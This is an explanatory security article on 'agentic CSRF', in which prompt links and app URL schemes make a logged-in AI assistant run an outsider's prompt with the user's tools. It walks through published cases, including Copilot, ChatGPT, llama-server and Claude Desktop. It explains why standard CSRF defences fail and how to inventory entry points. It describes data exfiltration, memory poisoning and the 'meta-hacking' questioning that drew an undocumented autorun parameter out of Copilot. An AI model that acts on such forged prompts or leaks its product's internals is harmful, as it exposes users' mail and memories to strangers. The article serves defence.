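# Agentic CSRF: links that make AI assistants act, and the origin checks meant to stop them

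## How a link can give an AI assistant a command

Agentic cross-site request forgery, or agentic CSRF, is an attack in which an outsider's link or web page submits a prompt to another person's logged-in AI assistant and makes the assistant use its tools. A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. Many assistants can be opened with a prompt link, which is a web address that contains a prompt. Some assistants put the text in the input box and wait for the user to send it. Others send it to the model as soon as the page opens, which lets the link's author issue a command under the login of the person who clicked.

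### From the click to the tool call

Take a fictional assistant at assistant.example. It can read its user's mail, fetch web pages and save memories, which are notes that carry over into later conversations. Its user, Ana, is logged in, and a colleague sends her this link:

`https://assistant.example/?q=How%20many%20unread%20emails%20do%20I%20have%3F`

The part after the first question mark holds URL parameters, named values that a page can read from its own address. This link has one parameter, `q`, and its value is the question "How many unread emails do I have?" (`%20` stands for a space and `%3F` for a question mark). If the assistant runs such prompts by itself, Ana's click sets off the following steps:

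1. The browser requests the page from assistant.example and attaches Ana's session cookie, a token that the site stored in her browser when she logged in and by which it recognizes her. According to CS 161's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a chapter of a university security textbook, the browser attaches this cookie automatically, even to a request that the user never meant to make.
2. The page loads and its script starts. The script runs in the assistant's origin, meaning the combination of scheme, host and port (here `https`, `assistant.example` and 443, the default port for https). Browsers use origins to keep one site's code away from another site's data. This script is the assistant's own, so the browser has no reason to hold it back, although someone other than Ana wrote the text in `q`.
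3. The script reads `q` and sends the question to the server as a chat message from Ana.
4. The model receives the question in the place where Ana's typed messages go. To answer it, the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run one of the functions that the developers have made available, in this case a mail search. Tenable, a security company, describes a real example in ChatGPT: a function named `open_url`, which visits a web address that the user supplies or the model picks.
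5. The assistant's software runs the search through a connector, a link to Ana's mail account that she authorized weeks ago. No consent screen appears, because she has already consented. The count comes back and the model writes its answer.

Ana sees a number she did not ask for, which harms no one. With a different prompt, the same five steps could save a false memory. They could also put a line from her email in a web address and fetch that address, which would send the line to whoever runs the server.

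### The bank transfer behind the name

Cross-site request forgery is much older than AI assistants. *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, in MDN's reference for web developers, explains it with the example of a bank. The bank's site makes a transfer whenever it receives a request for a certain address with a recipient and an amount among its parameters. An attacker builds a web page containing an image whose location is the transfer address. When a customer who is logged in to the bank opens the page, the browser tries to load the image by sending the bank a request with the customer's cookie attached, and the bank moves the money.

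MDN lists three conditions that make a site vulnerable to CSRF. The site changes something on its server in response to web requests, it relies on cookies alone to decide that a request came from the logged-in user, and the request contains only parameters that an attacker can predict. A prompt link that runs automatically meets much the same conditions. The prompt may change something, it runs with the authority of the victim's session, and the attacker doesn't have to guess any parameters because `q` accepts any text.

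A forged bank request arrives complete, with the recipient and the sum filled in, whereas a forged prompt is a set of instructions that a model has to interpret. The model may make one tool call or twenty, or refuse. OWASP's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a 2018 text from a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, limits the classic attack to requests that change something, because the attacker cannot see the reply. That limit is weaker for an assistant that has both a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out, because the attacker can write a prompt that tells the assistant to send them the answer. A developer who guards only the tools that change something therefore leaves private data, such as email, exposed.

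### Prefill and auto-run

In the third step above, the script sent the question straight to the server. An assistant that auto-runs in this way sends the link's text to the model when the page loads, before Ana has a chance to review it. An assistant that prefills puts the text in the input box and waits for the user to send it. Ana may then read, edit or delete the outsider's prompt, though she might also send it without reading it.

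Both behaviors exist in real products. *Prompt params*, a change to chat-ui, the open-source software behind the chatbot site HuggingChat, added a `prompt` parameter whose text goes into the input box as a draft. ChatGPT, by contrast, inserted and submitted the text of `q` without asking the user, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025). *Reprompt*, a report by the security company Varonis, demonstrates the same behavior in Microsoft's Copilot with a link whose `q` held only the word "Hello". Copilot processed the word as though the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Zenity Labs, a security research group, examined the part of ChatGPT in which users build automated agents and found that the link's text was "not merely placed into the prompt box" but submitted and executed. OpenAI and Microsoft have since issued fixes in response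 to these reports.

Published descriptions don't always distinguish between links that only fill in a prompt and links that also run it. Microsoft (2026), in research on links that plant memories in assistants, writes of addresses that "pre-fill prompts" and in the next sentence of instructions that "execute when clicked". Varonis likewise describes `q` as both filling the input field and running the prompt. So the word "prefill" in a product's documentation doesn't establish whether the product also runs the prompt. A quick test is to open a link containing a harmless question and see whether an answer appears without a keypress.

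An assistant may run a prompt automatically but still ask for the user's approval before using tools. *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) reports that the web interface of llama-server, a program for running language models on one's own machine, automatically runs the text in `q`. By default, the interface still asks the user before each tool runs, but the user can turn this off.

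### Why assistants accept prompts from links

Some uses of prompt links would be clumsy without auto-run, most clearly search. Browsers let a user add a custom search engine by entering a template address in which `%s` marks the place for the search terms. Hunner (2024), a programmer who wanted to start chats from the address bar, found that ChatGPT and Claude both had addresses that fit such a template. The browser then builds the prompt link itself, using the text typed in the address bar as the value of `q`. OpenAI's later Chrome extension, *ChatGPT search*, makes ChatGPT the default search engine and requires the user to be logged in. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Be Used as Default Safari Search Engine With New Extension* (2025) describes a counterpart for Safari, which redirects whatever the user types in the search bar to ChatGPT. People who search this way have already pressed Enter once,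 and if the link only prefilled the prompt, they would have to press it again for every search.

Share buttons put prompt links on other people's pages. Mintlify, a company whose software publishes technical documentation, offers a menu that lets readers open a page in ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and other tools. A reader who picks an assistant expects a conversation about that page, but the website decides what the link contains, and some websites add further instructions. Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, intended to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. A typical prompt was a request to summarize an article and then remember the publisher as a trusted source. The links sat behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI", all the companies were real businesses, and ready-made code for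 such buttons was freely available. Microsoft gives no success rate for these attempts, but notes that their effect varied between assistants and changed over time.

Firefox has its own menu for sending prompts to chatbots. Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox* describes how a user selects text on a page, right-clicks and picks a ready-made prompt: Summarize, Explain this, Quiz me or Proofread. Firefox then sends the prompt, the selected text and the page title to the chatbot the user has chosen. The browser's source code puts all this in the `q` parameter, except for Google Gemini, which gets it in a request header, a field sent alongside the address. The code also sets a maximum length for each chatbot, from 3,260 characters for Copilot to 9,350 for ChatGPT and 14,150 for Claude, so a prompt link can hold much more than a question.

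Firefox gives the makers of smaller assistants a reason to support `q` too. According to Mozilla's *AIChatbot*, a guide for administrators, the browser uses that parameter for any chatbot an organization adds, unless the administrator names another. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people host themselves, documents `q` in its instructions for the Firefox sidebar. The llama.cpp project, which produces llama-server, first introduced the parameter in March 2025, according to its *Server tests* page, and added it to its current web interface on 24 October 2025. The contributor of the October change noted having checked that it worked with Firefox's AI tools. Less than nine months later, Corona reported the same parameter as a way to attack llama-server's users.

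The developers added the `q` parameter for an ordinary purpose, to let a browser menu pass a prompt to the assistant. But a link in a stranger's email can carry the same `q` with the same text, and an assistant that looks only at the parameter cannot tell whether the prompt came from the menu or the email.

### What researchers call it

The reports use different names for the attack. Zenity Labs calls its finding, AgentForger, a cross-site request forgery, and Corona titled the llama-server report "User prompt injection (CSRF)". Both names emphasize that an outsider starts something that runs with the victim's login. Varonis uses "Parameter 2 Prompt" (P2P, or parameter-to-prompt) injection for the step in which a URL parameter becomes an instruction to the model. That term is narrower because it covers how the text gets in but not what the text then does. Microsoft's name, AI Recommendation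 Poisoning, describes the aim of the prompts it found. "Agentic CSRF" is a descriptive label for the attack as a whole, not an established term, so anyone searching for earlier cases should try the other names as well.

Tenable classifies the ChatGPT case as prompt injection, the broadest of these terms. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) defines a prompt injection as text that changes how a model behaves. The injection is direct when the attacker talks to the model, and indirect when the attacker hides instructions in something the model later processes, such as an email, a document or a web page.

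A prompt link has features of both direct and indirect injection. The text reaches the model in the user's own message, as in a direct injection, but its author acts through another person's session without opening the assistant, as in an indirect one. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from external content among its safeguards. This helps against a poisoned document, but not against a prompt link if the assistant has already treated the link's text as user instructions. An attacker can also combine a prompt link with an indirect injection. Tenable points out that the prompt in a link may ask for a summary of a web page that contains further instructions.

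### Text after the # in an ordinary address

Simonovich's own discovery, HashJack, also hides instructions in a link and is easy to confuse with a prompt link. It puts them in the fragment, the part of an address after the `#` sign, which browsers do not send to the web server. The link leads to an ordinary site, say Ana's bank, and the page loads unaltered. Nothing else happens until Ana asks her browser's built-in assistant about the page. Some of these assistants gave the model the page's full address, including the fragment, along with her question, and the model followed the hidden instructions.

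In Simonovich's tests, this worked against Perplexity's Comet browser, Copilot in Microsoft's Edge and Gemini in Google's Chrome, but not against Claude for Chrome or OpenAI's Atlas browser. All three vulnerable assistants produced misleading text or links, but only Comet, which can act on its own, also sent the user's data to an attacker's server in the background. Microsoft and Perplexity had applied fixes by the time Simonovich published in November 2025, while Google had classified the behavior as intended.

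HashJack is an indirect prompt injection, because the assistant reads the fragment as content while doing a task that the user requested. An address with a prompt after the `#` would instead be an ordinary prompt link if the page at assistant.example looked for prompts there and sent them to the model on loading. The two attacks differ in who starts the prompt. A check on where the prompt came from can catch a prompt link, because the outsider starts the prompt, but it would miss HashJack, because Ana typed the question herself.

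## Why ordinary CSRF defences do not stop these links

Web frameworks have long included CSRF defenses, and an assistant's developers have probably enabled some of them. Most of these check the request that triggers an action. When a prompt link causes the action, that request comes from the assistant's own page, so it passes.

### The requests in order

Suppose Ana is reading her mail in a browser tab at mail.example and clicks her colleague's link, the one containing the question about how many unread emails she has. The assistant's developers have protected the chat endpoint, the server address where the page sends messages. The endpoint accepts a message only if it has a valid CSRF token and comes from the assistant's own origin.

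1. The browser requests the page at `/?q=…` from assistant.example. This is a GET request, the kind that fetches pages, and it is cross-site, because a page on another site started it.
2. The server returns its genuine page. The page contains a CSRF token, a long random value that belongs to Ana's session.
3. The page's script reads the question out of `q`. Nothing leaves the browser in this step, so the server has nothing to inspect.
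4. The script sends the question to the chat endpoint in a POST request, the kind that submits data. It attaches the token, and the browser adds Ana's session cookie and an Origin header, which names the origin of the page that sent the request.

The server therefore receives two requests that differ in almost every respect a CSRF defense could check. SameSite, in the third row, is a setting that limits a cookie's cross-site use.

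| | Step 1: request for the page | Step 4: request to the chat endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Page that starts it | mail.example | assistant.example |
| CSRF token | none | valid |
| Session cookie | yes with SameSite=Lax, no with SameSite=Strict | yes with either setting |
| Origin header | none | `https://assistant.example` |
| Result | a web page | the prompt runs |

If Ana had typed the question herself, her browser would have sent the POST request with the same cookie, token and Origin header. A check on those three things therefore can't block the forged request without also blocking Ana's own questions. The forgery happened in step 3, when the script treated a stranger's text as hers.

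This pattern is older than AI assistants. Khodayari and Pellegrino call it client-side CSRF in *JAW* and date the first case, at Facebook, to 2018. Classic CSRF works because the server cannot tell a forged request from an intended one, whereas client-side CSRF exploits the site's own JavaScript, which builds a request from input the attacker controls. In one of their examples, a script in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, took an address from the part of the URL after the `#` and posted to it with a valid token while the page loaded.

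Khodayari and Pellegrino examined 106 web applications and found 12,701 forgeable requests of this kind in 87 of them. They built working attacks for 203 of the requests, in seven applications. So a forgeable request often gives an attacker nothing useful, and the danger depends on which part of it the attacker controls. In an assistant, the attacker may control only the prompt, but the prompt determines which tools run.

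### CSRF tokens

A CSRF token protects a site because an attacker cannot guess it. OWASP's *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends generating a secret, unpredictable value for each session and rejecting any request that lacks it. A token would have stopped the attack on the bank in the earlier example, because the page with the malicious image could not have supplied the value.

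CSRF tokens don't stop prompt links because the assistant's own page supplies the token. The page receives it in step 2, and the page's script attaches it in step 4 no matter who wrote the prompt. Some sites issue a new token for every request or bind it cryptographically to the session, but this doesn't help because the genuine script always has the current token. Custom headers fail for the same reason. Browsers stop a site from adding custom headers to requests for another site unless that site allows it, but here the assistant's script adds the header to a request for its own site.

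A developer could instead require a secret in the link, so that outsiders could not write a working link. This would also break the Firefox menu and the address-bar searches, because neither the browser nor the search template knows the secret. OWASP also advises against putting CSRF tokens in URLs, because URLs end up in browser histories and server logs. A secret might suit links that the assistant creates for its own use, such as a button in its notification emails.

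### SameSite cookies

*Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), the current cookie specification, describes two SameSite settings that restrict when a browser attaches a cookie to a cross-site request.

With SameSite=Lax, the browser attaches the cookie to a cross-site request only if the request takes the whole tab to a new address and uses a "safe" method such as GET. That stops the bank attack, because loading an image doesn't change the tab's address. Clicking a prompt link meets both conditions, so the browser sends the cookie. Bingler doesn't present Lax as a robust defense, because it is only "a speedbump" for an attacker who can open a new window or send the tab to another address.

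With SameSite=Strict, the browser withholds the cookie in step 1 but sends it in step 4. Step 4 is a new request, which the browser classifies by the page now in the tab. That page belongs to assistant.example, so the request is same-site, however Ana reached the page. Bingler describes how, when a user arrives at a sensitive page from another site, the request for the page lacks the Strict cookies but the page's later requests include them.

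Whether Strict stops a prompt link therefore depends on how the server responds to step 1. If it returns an error when the cookie is missing, as Bingler advises, no script loads and the attack fails. Many web applications instead send everyone the same page, and its script then requests the logged-in user's identity from the server. That request is also same-site, so it carries the cookie. The server recognizes Ana, and the script sends the prompt. Khodayari and Pellegrino identify this kind of preliminary request as a way around SameSite.

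Redirecting Ana to the login page can also fail. If the page detects that she already has a session and its script sends her back to the address she asked for, the browser repeats the original request. This time the request comes from a page on assistant.example, so the browser includes the Strict cookie.

Returning an error can also block legitimate visits. In Bingler's example, an employee clicks a link in webmail to a project they are allowed to see and gets a "not found" page. Bingler suggests using two cookies, a Lax one that permits reading and a Strict one that permits changes, and asking the user to log in again if the Strict one is missing. This doesn't help if the assistant checks for the Strict cookie at the chat endpoint, because by then the browser sends both. The server would have to detect in step 1 that the Strict cookie was missing and store that fact until step 4.

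Strict has another gap, which does not depend on how the application is built. The specification counts a request as same-site if no web page started it. This covers an address that Ana pastes into the address bar, and probably a link that she opens from a desktop mail program. In those cases the Strict cookie may already be present in step 1.

### Origin checks and CORS

Barth, Jackson and Mitchell proposed the Origin header in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2008). Sites could already check the Referer header, which contains the address of the page that started a request, but many networks removed it for privacy. Barth and colleagues bought 283,945 ad impressions to measure how often this happened. The header was missing for roughly 3 to 11 percent of users over unencrypted connections, too many for a site to turn away, but for at most 0.22 percent over HTTPS. The Origin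 header left out the private parts of the address, and browsers were to send it only with POST requests, so a browser following a link would not reveal where the user had come from.

That choice made sense for privacy, but it means an Origin check can't detect these links. The request in step 1 has no Origin header, and the header in step 4 gives the assistant's own origin. The Referer header in step 4 may be slightly more informative because it can contain the page's full address, including `q`. The server could then tell that the address held a prompt, but not who put it there.

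Barth and colleagues also require that sites make changes only in response to POST requests. An assistant whose server ran the prompt as soon as it received the GET request in step 1 would break this rule, and its developers would know what to fix. Ana's assistant follows the rule, since its GET request only returns a page. But the assistant's script then puts the GET parameter into a POST request, so the prompt still runs.

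Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) is a browser mechanism that lets a server allow pages from other origins to read its replies or send it certain kinds of request. Before sending a cross-origin request that an ordinary web form could not send, the browser asks the server for permission with a preflight request. The blog post *Cross-Site Request Forgery* notes that CORS was not designed to prevent CSRF, although the preflight can help. A prompt link triggers no preflight, because opening a page from a link doesn't require one and the request in step 4 stays within a single origin. Even the strictest CORS policy would therefore not block the link.

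Newer browser headers, chiefly Sec-Fetch-Site, describe where the request in step 1 came from. But OWASP's general policy for these headers makes an exception for GET requests that open a page. The exception is needed because, as MDN's *Fetch metadata* points out, nobody could follow a link to a site that refused every cross-origin request. Developers who adopt this policy unchanged will also allow prompt links.

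### Login

Requiring a login doesn't help, because the attack uses Ana's existing login. A second factor, such as a code from her phone, makes no difference if she already entered it this morning. If her session has expired, the site may ask her to log in and then send her on to the link she clicked, which sets off the prompt.

The login form needs its own protection. Barth and colleagues describe "login CSRF", in which a malicious page silently logs the victim in to the attacker's account. In their PayPal example, the victim then unknowingly adds a credit card to that account. With an assistant, Ana could similarly authorize a connector to her mail while logged in as the attacker. A token on the login form prevents this, but it doesn't stop a prompt link that Ana opens in her own account.

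### Where a token does work

Tokens do stop an attacker's page from posting to the chat endpoint without opening the assistant's page. A contributor to the website software Drupal, solimanharkas, reported that a chat feature for answering questions about a site's content did not require one. Its endpoint, `/api/ai-content-chat/ask`, accepted POST requests from any website, which could send it questions through a logged-in visitor's browser.

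The endpoint only returned text, but solimanharkas warned that outsiders could use up the site's AI credits or probe its indexed content. The second risk seems weaker, since a browser normally stops the attacking page from reading the reply, so the attacker would need to find some other leak. The proposed fix was to give the genuine page a token and have its script send the token with each question. An attacking page cannot read the genuine page, so it never gets the token. The project has since closed the issue as fixed.

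Drupal's main AI module had a more serious flaw of the same type. In versions before 1.0.2, the module's Deepchat chatbot lacked CSRF protection, a flaw that Drupal's security advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2025) rated "critical". According to OSV's database entry, *DRUPAL-CONTRIB-2025-003* (2025), an attacker could forge requests on behalf of a privileged user.

Checking a request's format can block forged requests, as a token does. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in the chat interface of Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents. Developers ran the interface on their own machines, and it didn't check the content type, the header that identifies a message's format. Any website a developer visited could post a prompt to it, and the agent would run its tools with the developer's credentials. Keeping the interface off the network didn't help, because the developer's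 own browser could reach it. Even tools that needed approval were exposed, because the endpoint accepted any approval decisions included in the request. If a server accepts only JSON, a format that web forms cannot send, the browser has to send a preflight request first, and the attack fails at that step.

A reviewer can tell the two attacks apart by checking which page sends the chat request. A token or a format check will stop a request sent from the attacker's page, but not one sent from the assistant's own page. An assistant needs protection against both attacks, because an attacker who can post straight to the endpoint does not need a link.

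### How far the comparison with CSRF holds

Barth and colleagues define CSRF as an attack on the integrity of a session, meaning that the attacker makes something happen in it. The attacker cannot see the reply, but even in 2008 there were ways to get data out anyway. Barth and colleagues report a Gmail flaw that was said to have let an attacker add a filter forwarding all of a user's mail, though the supposed victim later repudiated the story. If an assistant can send data out, the attacker doesn't need to change a setting first. If it has no tool for that, the attacker still mostly cannot get the data and is left with actions such as planting a false memory.

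The comparison with ordinary CSRF is weaker when one click starts several actions, because an assistant can use the result of one action to decide the next. An attacker's page can forge several requests in a row, but it cannot read the first reply and use it to write the second request. If a harmless link asks an assistant to find Ana's next free afternoon and reserve it for reading, the assistant checks her calendar, picks a day and creates the entry, even though the link's author knows neither her schedule nor the format of a calendar request. These chains can be long enough for a single link to lead to a working agent, as in Zenity Labs' AgentForger.

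The attack text is also ordinary language, which limits what a filter on the wording can do. A bank can reject a transfer with a malformed account number, but a forged prompt doesn't have to be malformed. For example, "How many unread emails do I have?" is a normal question for a user to ask, and it is a forgery only if an attacker wrote it instead.

Developers can expect only limited protection from the model's refusals. A model may refuse a suspicious prompt, which makes agentic CSRF less dependable for the attacker. But the attacker loses little when an attempt is refused, and can reword the prompt or send it to more people. The model also has no basis for refusing a request that would be fine coming from Ana, unless something indicates that the request came from elsewhere.

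### Reflected cross-site scripting

Some of these differences make prompt links more like another old attack, cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script to run inside a trusted site's page. In reflected XSS, the site copies text from the URL into the page without making it harmless, and the browser runs that text as code. As with a prompt link, the victim clicks a link to a genuine site, and the site's own page carries out what the attacker wrote in the URL.

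XSS better shows why the usual defenses fail and how much is at stake. Injected script sends its requests from inside the genuine page, where the CSRF token is, and so does an assistant that auto-runs `q`. OWASP warns that XSS can defeat all CSRF defenses. According to Barth and colleagues, those defenses don't attempt to guard against injected script, which damages the confidentiality of a session as well as its integrity.

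The fix for reflected XSS doesn't work for prompt links. A site prevents reflected XSS by escaping the text, which means rewriting the characters that have a special meaning in code so that the browser displays them instead of running them. A prompt has no such characters, and any plain sentence may be an instruction. Escaping also takes nothing useful away from a site, since nobody wants a web page to run code from its address. But a prompt link is meant to deliver an instruction, so an assistant that only displayed the text in `q` would lose the feature.

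XSS and prompt links also give the attacker different powers. Injected script can do almost anything that the page can, so if the assistant shows Ana an approval box before each tool call, the script could click "Allow" for her. A prompt can normally reach only the tools that the developers gave the model, which don't include the approval box. A confirmation step that would be useless against XSS can therefore work against a prompt link, unless the server accepts approvals from anyone, as Pydantic AI's did.

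### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the problem underlying both comparisons. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, which is a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

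Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had its own authority over the directory and the user's authority over the user's files, but it could not specify which one it was using. Bingler traces CSRF to the same fault. A URL determines what a request is for and a cookie authorizes it, so a browser may attach Ana's cookie to a request that an attacker chose. In XSS, the browser gives injected script the authority of the page that contains it.

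A prompt link exploits two confused deputies, first the browser and then the assistant. The browser opens a page that a stranger chose and attaches Ana's cookie. The assistant then uses Ana's mail connector to carry out a command that a stranger wrote. Ordinary CSRF defenses address the browser's mistake, but even a flawless one at the chat endpoint would not address the assistant's.

Hardy also noticed that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the operators gave the compiler permission to write to the system directory. A `q` parameter can become unsafe in a similar way. In a chatbot that can only produce text, running a stranger's question does little harm. The same code becomes a security hole when someone adds a mail connector, possibly someone on another team who never opens the file that reads `q`. A review of each new tool should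 therefore include the existing ways to send the assistant a prompt.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using for each file. Hardy found this clumsy, because some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents too. If prompt links followed this principle, a prompt would get only the authority its author could have granted, so a stranger's prompt would have no authority over Ana's mail.

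This is harder to do for an assistant than for the compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate parts of its code, and a programmer could label each part. By step 4, nothing in the message the model receives distinguishes Ana's words from a stranger's. The assistant's software has to record the difference no later than when the script reads `q`, and for every route by which a prompt can arrive.

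## Finding every route by which an outsider can start a prompt

An assistant's software can record a prompt's origin only where the prompt enters, and its developers may not know every entry point. The `q` parameter is the obvious one, but a desktop app, a browser extension or a URL left over from an old feature can lead to the same model and tools, often through code that another team wrote.

### Building the inventory

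An inventory of entry points needs one row for each address, header, app link or message that can carry an outsider's text into a prompt. Each row should record who can use that entry point, which may be anyone who can send the user a link or only software already on the user's computer. It should also record whether the text prefills the prompt or runs automatically, and which other settings, such as the model, the search mode or a template, can arrive with it. Finally, it should name the code that handles the text, because someone may have to change it.

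A developer can fill in the rows in this order:

1. Collect the entry points that the company has published, for example in help pages, search templates, share buttons and instructions for browser menus.
2. Find the function that sends a message to the model and list everything that calls it. Do the same for the code that fills the input box. Working backwards like this turns up routes whose parameter names nobody remembers.
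3. Repeat the search in the desktop and mobile apps, the browser extension and the server's redirect rules, which may be in separate code repositories.
4. Open each entry point from outside the assistant while logged in, using a harmless question, and note whether an answer appears without a keypress.
5. Repeat the test with the other settings, including values that the assistant should reject. Write down the date, the version and the account.

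Searching only for `q` would miss many routes. In chat-ui, for example, both the main chat page and the page for an individual model accept a `prompt` parameter. Each page has its own code for reading the URL, so securing only the main chat page would leave the other open.

Some routes carry the prompt outside the URL. According to the Google developer forum post *Set prompt to aistudio via url query parameter*, Chrome's `@gemini` shortcut sends the user's text to Gemini in a request header named `x-omnibox-gemini`. An ordinary link cannot set a header, so a stranger's email probably can't use this route, but a browser extension might. The route still needs a row in the table, with a shorter list of people who can reach it.

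An agent builder may also have its own prompt parameter. Fadilpašić (2026) reported an attack on ChatGPT's builder that needed only one phishing link, in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*.

### Settings that arrive with the prompt

In the ChatGPT case, Tenable noted that two other parameters in the link could set the model and turn on search. An attacker could use the model parameter to pick whichever model refuses least often.

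Open WebUI documents a longer list of link settings, which can select the model, turn on web search, activate tools by their IDs and load a web page into the chat as a document. One link could therefore supply a prompt, the tools to carry it out and a page containing more instructions. A newer version of the documentation describes a dialog that asks the user before loading the page, and nothing loads if the user cancels. The dialog covers only page loading, and a matching ID in the link still activates a tool, so a reviewer has to test each setting separately.

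LibreChat, another self-hosted chat interface, separates prefill from auto-run. A `prompt` or `q` parameter fills the input box, and adding `submit=true` sends the text without confirmation, which LibreChat recommends for launchers such as Raycast and Alfred. According to LibreChat's *Query Parameters*, the parameters work by default, though an administrator can stop `submit=true` from sending. An administrator who hasn't read that page may have an auto-run route enabled without knowing it. For some types of assistant, a link can also replace the standing instructions for that run. LibreChat also documents a parameter that lets certain Gemini models read the pages at web addresses in the message, which would matter to anyone who thought the assistant couldn't open web pages.

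NanoGPT, a service that offers models from several makers, has an `ask` parameter that fills in the prompt and submits it when the page loads. Two shorter addresses, `/ask` and `/conversation`, redirect to the page that accepts this parameter. Both belong in the inventory because a filter for the full address may miss them. NanoGPT also warns that undocumented parameters "may change without notice". These are hard to find from outside, but an attacker who finds one can use it as easily as a documented one.

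### An undocumented parameter in Copilot

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack that depended on such a parameter in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. If the link contained only the `q` parameter, Copilot put the text in the input box and the user still had to press Enter. If the link also contained `autorun=1`, Copilot ran the prompt on page load, with access to the victim's connected apps and memory. The prompt kept running even if the victim closed the tab immediately.

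The researchers got the parameter's name from Copilot itself. They first asked how to run a prompt without any action by the user, and Copilot replied that this was impossible because prompts needed the user's intent. They then asked natural-sounding follow-up questions about the reasons it had given, covering the structure of Copilot's URLs, links that open a particular screen, and what happens when a page loads with text already in the prompt box. Each refusal came with a technical explanation that narrowed the search. One explanation included the name of an undocumented parameter, how it used to behave, and the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers built the link as described, and the prompt ran.

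Varonis calls this technique "meta-hacking" and considers it applicable to any agent that people can question in ordinary language. One success is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Models also make up plausible details about the products they are part of, so someone using this method could spend days trying parameters that never existed. Even here, Copilot was right about the parameter's name but wrong about the protections, and opening the link was the only way to tell. Still, the method takes little effort to try, and an attacker could also have guessed `autorun`, so developers shouldn't rely on an obscure name to protect a parameter.

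At the fourth step, a tester who opened a Copilot link with only `q` in it would have recorded "prefill". To get the row right, someone has to read the code between filling the box and sending the message, and find every condition under which the message is sent. Parameters that the team believes it has retired need the same test as live ones.

### Did Copilot's q run by itself?

Reprompt, an earlier Copilot report from the same company, contradicts CoSnitch on this point. In Reprompt, a link with only the `q` parameter ran immediately, and the full attack link that Varonis printed has no second parameter. Dolev Taler, one of the researchers, also said in Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) that the task "is immediately executed" once the user clicks. The contradiction therefore probably doesn't come from loose wording in Reprompt.

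Microsoft may have changed how Copilot handles `q` between the two investigations. The closest evidence is *Copilot Web App* (Jeloudev, 2025), a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 7 November 2025, about a month before Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft. Jeloudev, who had been using Copilot as a browser search engine, wrote that links with `q` used to fill the chat box, but that Copilot now showed the question at the top of the page, left the box empty and needed an extra click to start the conversation.

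Jeloudev's account supports a change in behavior in late 2025, but it doesn't match either report exactly. Jeloudev remembered the box being filled, whereas Reprompt describes a prompt that ran. Jeloudev then found the box empty, whereas CoSnitch describes a filled one. Jeloudev asked for a member of the Copilot team to confirm whether the change was intentional, but the only official-looking reply was an AI-generated answer that repeated the complaint. Microsoft may instead have served different versions to different accounts, as OpenAI did when it first gave a fix for ChatGPT's `q` to 1 percent of users.

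No source resolves the discrepancy, and it would be hard to settle now. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its own servers, so nobody outside the company can install last year's Copilot to test the link.

*It's Dead Jim?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a similar change in ChatGPT. The poster had used a ChatGPT link with search and model settings as a default search engine, but one day the link stopped running the question and only opened a prompt box. The address was the same, so a test from the previous week would have given the wrong answer. The inventory therefore needs a date beside each result, and a team should repeat the tests after every release.

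### Interfaces that people host themselves

A link can also reach an assistant whose address works only on the user's own machine, such as Pydantic AI's interface, because the user's browser can open that address. The attacker has to know or guess the address, which is easier when the user has kept the default port.

llama-server's web interface automatically runs the prompt in a link's `q` parameter, but by default the model cannot run a command until the user approves it. According to Corona, the user can allow a tool once or always. Choosing "always" also removes the approval step from later conversations, including those started by a stranger's link. If the user has done this for a tool that runs shell commands, the link's author could run any command on the machine.

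An API key, a secret that a program must present before the server will answer, doesn't help if the victim's interface already has it. The genuine page sends the key, as it would a CSRF token, no matter who wrote the prompt. The key does keep out strangers who contact the server directly, but it doesn't change the inventory's row for `q`. According to Corona, the effective measures are switching off the web interface, leaving tools disabled, keeping the confirmation step and running the program in a sandbox, which limits what the program can access on the machine.

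The same interface has had a second route. It can run inside another window, such as a panel in a code editor, and the surrounding window can pass it text in a message. At first this only filled the input box. In 2025 igardev and Nguyen, in *change setText command from parent window to also send the message*, made the interface send the text automatically, to support a VS Code extension. A row in the inventory can go out of date after a change like this, because the command is still called `setText`, which suggests that it only fills the box. A reviewer would also need to find out which windows may send the message, because an editor's panel is a much safer sender than an arbitrary website.

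### Links that open an app

Many desktop apps register their own address scheme with the operating system. For instance, a link beginning with `mailto:` opens a mail program, and the operating system passes the rest of the link to that program. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* (July 2026) reports an attack called PromptFiction that used Claude Desktop's scheme, `claude://`.

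Claude's website and desktop app both accepted a prompt in the `q` parameter. The website only put the text in the input box, but the app opened a new chat and submitted the prompt without giving the user a chance to review it. The researchers demonstrated this with a link that asked for a joke. Such a link could appear in a web page, a chat message, a document or a search result. An inventory with a single row for "`q` in Claude" would have recorded the website's behavior and missed the app's.

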